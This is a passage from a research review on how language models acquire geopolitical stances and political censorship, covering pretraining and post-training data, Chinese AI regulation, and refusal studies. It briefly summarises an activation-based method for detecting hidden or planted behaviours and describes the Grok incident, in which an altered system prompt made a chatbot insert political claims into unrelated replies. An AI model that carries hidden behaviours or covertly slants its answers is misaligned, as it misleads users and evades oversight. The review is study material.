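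Post-training can also hide a preference. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites research in which models showed little racial prejudice when the prompt named a person's race, but a lot when the person's dialect only hinted at it. GLM may be a geopolitical example. Its base model leaned strongly against China without reasoning. Its chat model looked neutral when it had to answer immediately, but also leaned strongly against China after reasoning. Bladon and Bent suggest that post-training changed the start of GLM's answers but not the preference behind its reasoning.

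### The subjects the scenarios leave out

To treat both countries equally, Bladon and Bent wrote scenarios in which either could play either part. This requirement excluded Taiwan, Xinjiang, Hong Kong and the Tiananmen Square massacre, on which they expect Chinese developers' preferences to be strongest. A base model could be neutral about an invented airspace incident and still repeat official claims about Taiwan. The scenarios also can't show whether post-training has more influence on the excluded subjects, where developers have the most reason to intervene.

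One small study suggests that a Chinese base model may not be neutral on such subjects. In *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, Sanchez (2026) tested Qwen3 8B, a newer Qwen base model, on 31 facts about politically sensitive subjects in China. For each fact, Sanchez compared the model's probability for a true statement with its probabilities for false alternatives that matched an official or evasive account.

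The model gave the true statement a higher probability than the false one in 14 of the 31 cases. It did so for eight of the nine neutrally phrased facts but only one of the five most provocative ones. For example, it gave a higher probability to a false statement about the legacy of the Tiananmen massacre than to the fact that China censors discussion of it. Sanchez attributes the problem to post-training, but a base model hasn't had post-training. If the bias toward false statements is real, it probably came from the pretraining text.

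The result may also be an artefact of the method. Sanchez added up the log-probabilities of all the words in each statement, which penalises longer statements. The study didn't test a model from outside China on the same statements. An American base model might also have preferred some of the bland false ones, because their wording is more common.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) compares models' activations instead of their answers. Activations are the numbers that each layer of a model produces as it processes a prompt. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5's base model to reproduce the chat model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The retrained model learned to imitate much of what post-training had changed, but few of the prompts covered subjects that rarely come up in ordinary use.

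The researchers then gave both models 518 groups of ten prompts on many subjects and measured how much the models' activations still differed. A large remaining difference suggests that the chat model handles a subject in a way that the retrained base model did not learn from ordinary prompts. For Qwen, the largest difference was on politically sensitive topics in China. The paper reports it as 3.6 to 5.0 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, depending on the measure and the part of the paper.

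In the same comparison of a base and a chat model from Meta's Llama 2, the difference on these topics was slightly below average, so post-training does not produce the Qwen result in every model. The Qwen result suggests that Qwen's handling of these topics changed during post-training, and it covers the subjects that Bladon and Bent left out.

The signal was modest, with an older DeepSeek model scoring only 0.85 or 1.76, depending on the measure. Hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately planted in other models scored much higher, from about 7 to more than 200 on one measure. The comparison also relies on a single control, Llama 2, whose developer had no obvious reason to treat Chinese politics specially. A more informative control would test whether Llama's base and chat models differ most on subjects that are sensitive in the United States.

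A difference in activations doesn't show how the model's answers changed. Qwen's chat model may praise the Chinese government, refuse to answer, or just be more cautious. Haselhorst and colleagues write in one passage that they are highly confident the behaviour was deliberate, but they correctly acknowledge in their limitations that comparing base and chat models can't establish intent.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used a different method that does show how an internal difference affects a model's answers. They trained a program to break down the activations of two chat models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, into recurring patterns, some shared and some unique to one model. One pattern unique to Qwen concerned alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening or weakening it changed how much the model censored its answers and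 repeated the party's claims. Strengthening a pattern unique to Llama made that model assert American superiority.

Both models had already been through post-training, so the study can't show when they acquired these patterns. Applying the same method to a Qwen base model and its chat model could help show this. If the base model already had the party pattern, post-training would at most have made it more active. If only the chat model had it, that would be strong evidence that post-training created it.

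### Language in the base models

Bladon and Bent's base models also showed language gaps, which post-training can't have caused. The table shows how much each model's score for China rose or fell when the researchers switched the whole prompt from English to Chinese.

| Model | Change in base model | Change in chat model |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4 | +0.81 | +0.25 |
| Mistral | +0.60 | +2.64 |
| Baichuan 2 | +0.32 | −0.47 |
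| Yi 1.5 | +0.22 | +0.88 |
| Gemma 4 | +0.13 | +0.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 | +0.13 | −0.99 |
| Llama 3 | +0.06 | +0.69 |

All seven base models moved towards China after post-training. The researchers list these changes but don't test them as a group, so the following figures are calculated from their data. If each model were equally likely to move either way, the probability of all seven moving in the same direction would be 2/128, or about 0.016. The average change is 0.32, which multiplies the odds in China's favour by about 1.4.

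The two largest changes come from GLM and Mistral, whose base-model scores are doubtful. Without them, the average change falls to 0.17, which multiplies the odds by about 1.2. All five remaining models still moved towards China, but the probability of that happening by chance rises to about 0.06.

Translation is a more serious problem because it could affect every model in the same way. Claude translated the scenarios in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency. If the translation made China's conduct sound slightly more reasonable, all seven models could have moved towards China even if they had learned nothing different from Chinese text. Their agreement would then not count as seven separate pieces of evidence.

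The changes also weren't clearly larger in models pretrained on more Chinese text. Qwen's base model moved by only 0.13, the same as Google's Gemma. The results may reflect a small effect of training text, consistent with the language gap in BLOOM's base models, but they need to be repeated with independent human translations.

Post-training did not reliably enlarge the gap. The average increase of 0.20 could easily be due to chance, and in Chinese, the Qwen and Baichuan chat models sided with China less than their base models did.

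Bladon and Bent changed the language of the scenario and the question separately to see which part of the prompt mattered. Mistral's chat model scored −3.02 when both were in English and −0.07 when both were in Chinese. With only the scenario in Chinese, it scored −0.03, so they concluded that the scenario's language accounts for nearly all of the change. But with only the question in Chinese, it scored −1.09, which removed almost two-thirds of the original preference. Each change had a large effect on its own, and changing both had less effect than the sum of the two.

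### Following a stance through open training data

Researchers can follow a stance through OLMo 3's training because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the training text and the model versions saved after each stage. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) uses both to compare the political content of the text with the model's answers.

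They drew large samples from each stage's data and had language models classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They also identified whether documents supported or opposed positions on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. For each issue they calculated

stance of the data = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents).

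The study measured the model's stance using 239 statements from voting guides in seven European countries. The model answered each statement 2,160 times, 30 times in each of 72 forms. The table shows the correlations between the stances in the data and the model's stances across the eight issues.

| Training stage | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation with the resulting model |
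|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Final part of pretraining | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Example answers | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Preference ratings | 4.46 | 0.93 |

The base model already leaned the same way as the later versions on these issues, and post-training mainly changed how strongly. Qwen's preference for China, by contrast, appeared only after post-training. The kind of question may explain the difference. People write a great deal about welfare and migration, so a base model can learn positions on them directly. Bladon and Bent's scenarios are invented, so a model has to apply what it has learned about two countries to an incident absent from its training data.

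The correlations can't show which data the model learned its stance from. All the collections leaned in the same direction on each issue, so a model that learned everything in pretraining could still match the post-training data closely. The correlations are also imprecise because they cover only eight issues. The first correlation has a margin of error from 0.62 to 0.99. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge their results don't show that changing the data would change the model.

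The study covers mostly domestic policy, and only in English, so its results don't carry over to disputes between states, though its method could be used to study them. For the South China Sea, researchers could count the documents in the data for each training stage that support China's position or a rival's, then ask each saved version of the model about the dispute. If the base model's stance matched the pretraining text and then changed after training on example answers that favored the other side, the post-training data would be the likely cause.

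Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, went further by doing the post-training themselves. They trained each copy of the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on one of two popular sets of example answers and tracked the models' stances on subjects such as immigration and abortion. One set came from WildChat's ChatGPT conversations, and 72.3% of its relevant examples were neutral. The other, Alpaca, consists of machine-written tasks and answers, and 67% of its relevant examples supported the position in question.

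The models took on the stance of their examples, often early in training. On immigration, training a small Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points. Training another copy on Alpaca raised it by only one point and made supportive answers 15 points more likely. Both copies started with the same parameters, so the difference came from the examples.

Later training on preference ratings changed the models' stances little, because the preferred and rejected answers in commonly used datasets usually took similar stances. When Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset in which the two answers took opposite sides, one training method raised support for immigration by 53 points. Preference ratings can therefore change a stance considerably if human or model raters consistently favor one side.

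These results weaken the contrast between humans and data in Bladon and Bent's title. Post-training also works through data, and people choose the data for both pre-training and post-training. The developers of WildChat and Alpaca wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to take positions on immigration. Language models wrote some of the examples. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat made models neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. A model could acquire a geopolitical stance in the same unplanned way.

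*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) uses a design that could separate the two stages more cleanly. The researchers swapped post-training data between base models and tested whether the resulting models had more similar biases when they shared a base model or post-training data. The base model mattered more, but the biases were errors of reasoning rather than political views. For geopolitics, researchers could fine-tune Qwen's and Llama's base models on the same two sets of example answers, one that favours China and one that doesn't. If both models adopted the stance in the examples, post-training would be enough to create it. If Qwen moved towards China much more readily, its pretraining would have made that shift easier.

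## Evidence of government pressure on developers

Developers decide what goes into post-training, but a government may have told them what to put there. To find out whether one did, researchers need evidence from outside the model, such as the text of a law or records of how officials enforce it. They can also check whether models' behaviour changed around the time the law took effect.

### What Chinese law requires

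China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, a 2026 study by Pan and Xu in PNAS Nexus, describes the parts that concern politics. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before releasing the services to the public.

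The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism* explains that only organisations that offer AI to the public have to go through China's security review. Pan and Xu therefore overstate the rule when they write that all Chinese models need government approval before release. The requirement applies to the public service, not to the model's parameters, which people abroad may download and run themselves.

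National standards turn these general duties into tests. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the first standard, from February 2024, included guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history. Its successor took effect on 1 November 2025, and CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), gives the thresholds that assessors apply.

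| What assessors check | Minimum sample | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training text | Not fixed | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Filtered training text, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
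| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The first two checks extend the government's influence to pretraining. If a developer drops a foreign news site because too much of its content fails the 5% test, the government has changed the training text without publishing or deleting any text itself. A researcher who later found a pro-China stance in the base model would correctly attribute it to the data, but the law would have helped select that data.

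The last two checks mean a company can't comply by making its model refuse all political questions. The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs". An answer that harms the national image also counts as a failure, so the safest response is often the official account. This may be one reason DeepSeek's R1 gave stock statements far more often than plain refusals.

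DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and 01.AI helped draft the standard, alongside universities and state bodies such as a research institute of the police ministry, so some of the companies under pressure helped shape the requirements they face. The standard is formally only a recommendation, and CSET's editors doubt that officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely. But regulators use it for filing and testing, so a company that ignores it may be unable to launch its service.

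### How officials enforce the rules

By the end of March 2025, companies had filed 346 services, including DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, according to CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports a total of 748 by the end of that year. The CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (国家网信办, 2026) gives a total of 1,245 by 31 October 2026, plus 955 applications that run on models already filed.

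A filing proves that a company went through the process, but not that it changed any answers to pass. Pan and Xu quote the CAC's more specific account of a campaign it ran from April to July 2025. According to the CAC, Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict rules for collecting web pages, and 360 and DeepInsight improved their systems' ability to block politically sensitive and pornographic content.

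This evidence is unusually direct because it names companies that changed their training text or filters during a government campaign. But the regulator had an interest in presenting its campaign as a success, and the passage gives no examples of answers from before and after. Pan and Xu also cite the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, which reported that CAC teams auditing models focused strongly on politically sensitive questions.

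Published penalties tend to concern procedure. In September 2026, the state news agency Xinhua reprinted ten of the CAC's recent cases in *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (新华网, 2026). A company in Jiangsu received a warning because it had not completed a security assessment for two websites that passed users' questions to several large models. Regulators ordered a company in Sichuan to take its chatbot offline because it lacked labels on AI-generated content and did not meet the assessment rules. Neither case mentions a political answer, so they show that companies can be penalized for skipping the assessment but not which answers would fail it.

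The police also inspect models that companies have already filed. *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026), a December report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, says that year's inspections found most operators still concentrating their protective effort on making models say fewer wrong things, with little verifiable control over how data and outputs were used. This suggests that companies expect officials to judge them mainly on what their models say, though the "wrong things" need not be political.

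### American and Russian rules

The United States government has put pressure on developers through its buying power instead of a licensing system. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

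Companies can ignore the order if they don't sell to the federal government, but they must follow the Measures to legally offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. The order's main examples of bias come from domestic arguments over race and gender, and it doesn't tell developers which country to favour in a dispute. The order could still affect other users if a developer changed its main model to win federal contracts rather than maintain a separate version.

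Russian developers work under general speech laws, including a March 2022 law that made it a crime to spread "false information" about the armed forces. A chatbot that described the killings in Bucha accurately could create legal trouble for its owner, even without AI-specific rules. The Russian state could also exert pressure as the majority owner of Sberbank, which develops the GigaChat model. A request from a majority shareholder might leave no public record.

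### Nine models and 145 questions

Pan and Xu's study is the most direct attempt to link Chinese regulation to models' answers. They asked four Chinese and five American models about 145 subjects in Chinese politics. The subjects came from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages the government had blocked. For most models, they asked each question in 100 separate conversations. They counted an answer as a refusal if it was under 100 characters and contained a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I don't know".

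| Model | Year | Refused in Chinese | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60.23% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | about 36% | about 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% | about 18% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% | 8% |
| Five American models | 2023, except GPT-4o (2025) | 0 to 2.8% | 6 to 10% |

The inaccuracy figures for the American models leave out the two versions of Llama, which sometimes answered Chinese questions in English. Seven of the nine models date from 2023, so the results mostly describe the first generation of Chinese chatbots.

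The gap in refusals is too large to be explained by a few unusual questions. Other signs of censorship are less consistent. BaiChuan, which refused most often, was no less accurate than some American models. Even excluding refusals, the Chinese models' answers were shorter on average, but length varied a lot between models. In Pan and Xu's supplementary figures, ChatGLM's remaining answers averaged 447 characters and DeepSeek's around 400, compared with about 385 for GPT-4.

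Some inaccurate answers look like evasion, such as one that described internet censorship only as managing the internet "in accordance with the law". Others might result from ignorance. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. A company instructed to hide Liu's story would be unlikely to choose that answer, but a model trained on little text about Liu might make it up.

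### Testing Pan and Xu's argument

Pan and Xu reason that if training text explained the refusals, Chinese models would refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more often in Chinese, but this gap was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. They conclude that training text can't be the whole explanation.

That conclusion depends on Chinese text mostly affecting answers in Chinese. A gap between languages doesn't measure any effect they share, and in Waight and colleagues' experiment, Chinese state news also changed Llama's English answers. Chinese text could therefore have raised refusals almost equally in both languages.

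The questions also weren't fully equivalent in the two languages. The Chinese prompt about 1989 uses the term "June Fourth incident", while the English one uses "Tiananmen Square protests and massacre". Another prompt uses "internet commentators" in Chinese but "50 Cent Party", a mocking name for them, in English. The more provocative English wording could have increased English refusals and made the language gap look smaller. Ernie Bot received no English prompts, so the comparison covers only three Chinese models.

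Web pages rarely contain a chatbot's apology for not answering, which is a better reason to doubt that pretraining text caused the refusals. Models mostly learn to refuse in post-training, or a filter blocks their answers. The high refusal rates therefore suggest that developers caused them, regardless of the language gap.

Pan and Xu next looked at 30 less sensitive subjects, including Xi Jinping, the Great Chinese Famine and China's law on charities. If Chinese models refused more often because they were weaker or because their makers had different commercial aims, they should also refuse more often than American models on these subjects. The gap in refusal rates was much smaller, which is good evidence against general technical weakness.

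Pan and Xu's comparison with less sensitive subjects is weaker evidence against an effect of training text. They searched for those subjects on Baidu, China's censored search engine, and confirmed that information was available. Chinese developers could therefore collect plenty of text on these subjects, but much less on the protests and dissidents whose coverage censors had removed. A model that refused because it knew too little would show the same pattern. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the refusals of DeepSeek's R1 well, since Naseh and colleagues got it to answer most of the questions it normally censored, but nobody has reported a similar check on BaiChuan or Ernie Bot.

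The last part of the argument concerns timing. ChatGLM, whose tested version came from before the Measures took effect, refused 10% of the questions. The three later Chinese models averaged about 43%. American models stayed between 0 and 2.8% throughout, so their rate can't have risen by more than 2.8 points. A rough difference-in-differences is therefore

(43 − 10) − (at most 2.8) = at least 30 percentage points.

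The calculation assumes that the other three companies' models would have behaved like ChatGLM before August 2023. ChatGLM grew out of academic research, and Pan and Xu acknowledge that this may explain its lower rate. The three later models also differed widely under the same law, and the 28-point gap between BaiChuan and Ernie Bot is almost as large as the supposed effect of the Measures. With only one early model, researchers can't separate the effect of the date from the effect of the developer.

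ChatGLM wasn't free of regulation either. The regulator had published a stricter draft of the Measures in April 2023. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview by the law firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026), lists an even earlier set of rules for services that generate text or images, in force since January 2023. ChatGLM already refused about 10 percentage points more often than GPT-3.5, a difference almost three times its standard error. Its developers may have been preparing for the new rules, following the old ones or choosing to be cautious on their own.

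Pan and Xu found that Chinese developers' models avoid politically sensitive subjects much more than American ones do, and that a general lack of capability doesn't explain the difference. The law gives Chinese developers an obvious reason to restrict their models, but Pan and Xu state that their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals. The study also can't show how much the developers would have restricted without the law.

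### Refusals in Chinese, Russian and Western models

Testing models from more countries helps show whether such restrictions occur only in places with strict laws. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) examined 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel. They prompted each model with "Tell me about" followed by a name, for up to 2,371 political figures, in the official UN languages it supported. Of 156,486 answers, 3.3% were refusals.

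The researchers sorted refusals by their likely mechanism. An error message, or the same sentence in reply to many different questions, suggests a filter outside the model. A refusal worded differently each time suggests that the model learned it in training. DeepSeek and Google's Gemini returned errors, while the two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, often gave canned replies. All the models also produced some refusals with varied wording. This method helps locate a restriction, but it can't show whether a company installed a filter for its own reasons or for a regulator.

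GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when asked in Russian and about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. One would expect these patterns if home governments cared most about what their own citizens read.

With its default safety filters on, Gemini refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries, although no American law required this. A company may avoid discussing politicians in its main markets because mistakes about them are embarrassing or costly. Disproportionate refusals about domestic figures are therefore consistent with government pressure but don't prove it. The researchers note that it is often impossible to tell whether a restriction was intentional.

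Low refusal rates can also be misleading. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to describe Chinese figures, but its answers often left out facts that at least 80% of the models included. This finding is tentative because the models' answers agreed on any criminal accusation for only nine of the 57 Chinese figures. Most of the models were also Western, so the facts their answers shared may reflect a Western view of what matters about a person.

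### When questions about other countries get answers about China

Some Chinese models bring up the Chinese state even when nobody has asked about it. For *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), CEIAS, a Slovakia-based institute that studies Asia, put the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan to four recent Chinese models. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia but soon turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party and its promotion of "a community with a shared future for mankind".

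Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3. A score of 0 meant the answer made no irrelevant mention of China, and a 3 meant it barely addressed the country in question and resembled official Chinese rhetoric. The table shows the share of answers that scored 2 or 3 on the ten most sensitive topics.

| Model | Asked in English | Asked in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
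| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |

The subject of a question affected the answer more than the country it concerned. Questions about food or geography produced normal answers for every country except Taiwan, while questions about human rights or political opposition often produced official phrases, whether the country was a friend or a rival of China. Qwen's answer to a question about Taiwan's national cuisine began with the statement that Taiwan is "an inalienable part of China".

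CEIAS thinks these diversions probably stem from China's AI rules, and the wording is consistent with that. But nothing in the standard calls for a model to praise China's foreign policy when someone asks about Australia. The government may have caused the diversions unintentionally. A company complying with the rules may have trained its model to give official answers about human rights in China, which led the model to answer the same way about every country. In Naseh and colleagues' experiment, a small Qwen model trained on censored answers about Taiwan also began to censor other subjects.

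The differences between companies suggest that the law gives them considerable discretion. In English, GLM-5 diverted 8% of its answers and Kimi 41%, although both developers face the same rules. Part of that difference may come from how the test was run. CEIAS reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosting companies, which may add their own instructions or run modified versions. It asked each question only once per language and included no models from outside China for comparison.

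### Censorship at home and stances abroad

A model that refuses to discuss Chinese dissidents doesn't necessarily support China in its disputes with other states. Apart from questions about Taiwan, only one of Pan and Xu's 145 prompts concerned a territorial dispute, the clashes between China and Vietnam in the South China Sea in 2011. BaiChuan refused prompts about democratic movements most often, followed by ethnic issues and protests. It refused less often on sovereignty, a category that included Hong Kong, Taiwan and the South China Sea.

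BaiChuan refused more of Pan and Xu's questions than any other model, yet Baichuan 2's chat model showed no clear preference for China over other countries in Bladon and Bent's forced-choice test. The versions may differ, and the test's scenarios left out Taiwan and other subjects on which official positions are strictest. Still, a prediction of the model's stance on an airspace incident based on its refusal rate would probably have been wrong.

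CEIAS's results come closer to measuring a stance when China is a party to the dispute. When asked about other countries' policies on Taiwan, Qwen gave heavily China-centred answers in 86% of cases, DeepSeek in 81%, Kimi in 75% and even GLM-5 in 42%. China's official line is one side of this dispute, and the ban on undermining national unity gives companies a clear legal reason to repeat that line.

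The legal link is weaker for disputes between other states. Cook's article for CEPA describes how Estonia's foreign intelligence service asked DeepSeek about the atrocities in Bucha. DeepSeek vaguely acknowledged international concern and added that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue." The answer protects China's image and avoids blaming Russia, but it doesn't defend the killings, so recording it as pro-Russian would confuse evasion with support.

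### Telling a government's demand from a company's choice

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of the American company xAI, began inserting comments about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions on the social network X that told it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change had bypassed its review process and broken its internal policies, and promised to publish Grok's system prompts and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

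No evidence has emerged that a government asked for the change. xAI attributes it to someone inside the company, though xAI had reasons to blame an individual rather than a company decision. The timing and content alone could have suggested government pressure, because the Trump administration had just admitted a group of white South Africans as refugees, and xAI's owner, Elon Musk, was working for the administration and had made similar claims about South Africa. Agreement between a model and its home government is therefore not enough to show that the government caused it.

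The Chinese evidence differs because it includes published demands, compulsory assessments and a regulator's account of what named companies changed. However, public records usually don't show how government pressure on a company affected a particular answer. CEIAS notes that providers don't publish their keyword lists or the questions they use to check for excessive refusals. A document showing that a developer rewrote an example answer after an assessor rejected it would be much stronger evidence of that effect than a filing number.

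Release dates are more useful when researchers follow the same companies over time. Researchers could put Pan and Xu's questions to successive downloadable models from several Chinese developers, released before and after August 2023, February 2024 and November 2025, with foreign models as a comparison. If refusals rose at most Chinese companies after the same date, and only on subjects that the new rule covered, regulation would be a more convincing explanation than separate company decisions.

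Comparing a hosted service with a downloaded copy shows how far a company went to restrict its model. Pan and Xu found that Ernie Bot's service sometimes told users to change the subject and then deleted the conversation, which only software around the model can do. If a company applied such a filter in China and removed it abroad, the law would be a likely reason, though customers in China and abroad might also want different products. Restrictions that remain in downloaded parameters, like those in DeepSeek's R1, are harder to interpret. The developer may believe in them, or may find it cheaper to train one model for every market.

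Companies that act before a rule takes effect make all these comparisons harder. A draft of the November 2025 standard was public by May 2024, and the companies that helped write it could have adjusted their models early. A comparison of models from just before and after November 2025 might show no change, even if the standard had a large effect.

When a company shapes its model to satisfy a demand it anticipates, that counts as government influence if the company would have built a different model without the prospect of punishment, even if no official has ordered anything. Researchers can rarely observe what the company would have built otherwise, but some cases come close. A Chinese developer might release a research model that is not intended for the public in China, and so not have to file it with regulators. If that model discussed Tiananmen freely while the same company's public chatbot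 refused, the company's own convictions would be an unlikely reason for the refusal.
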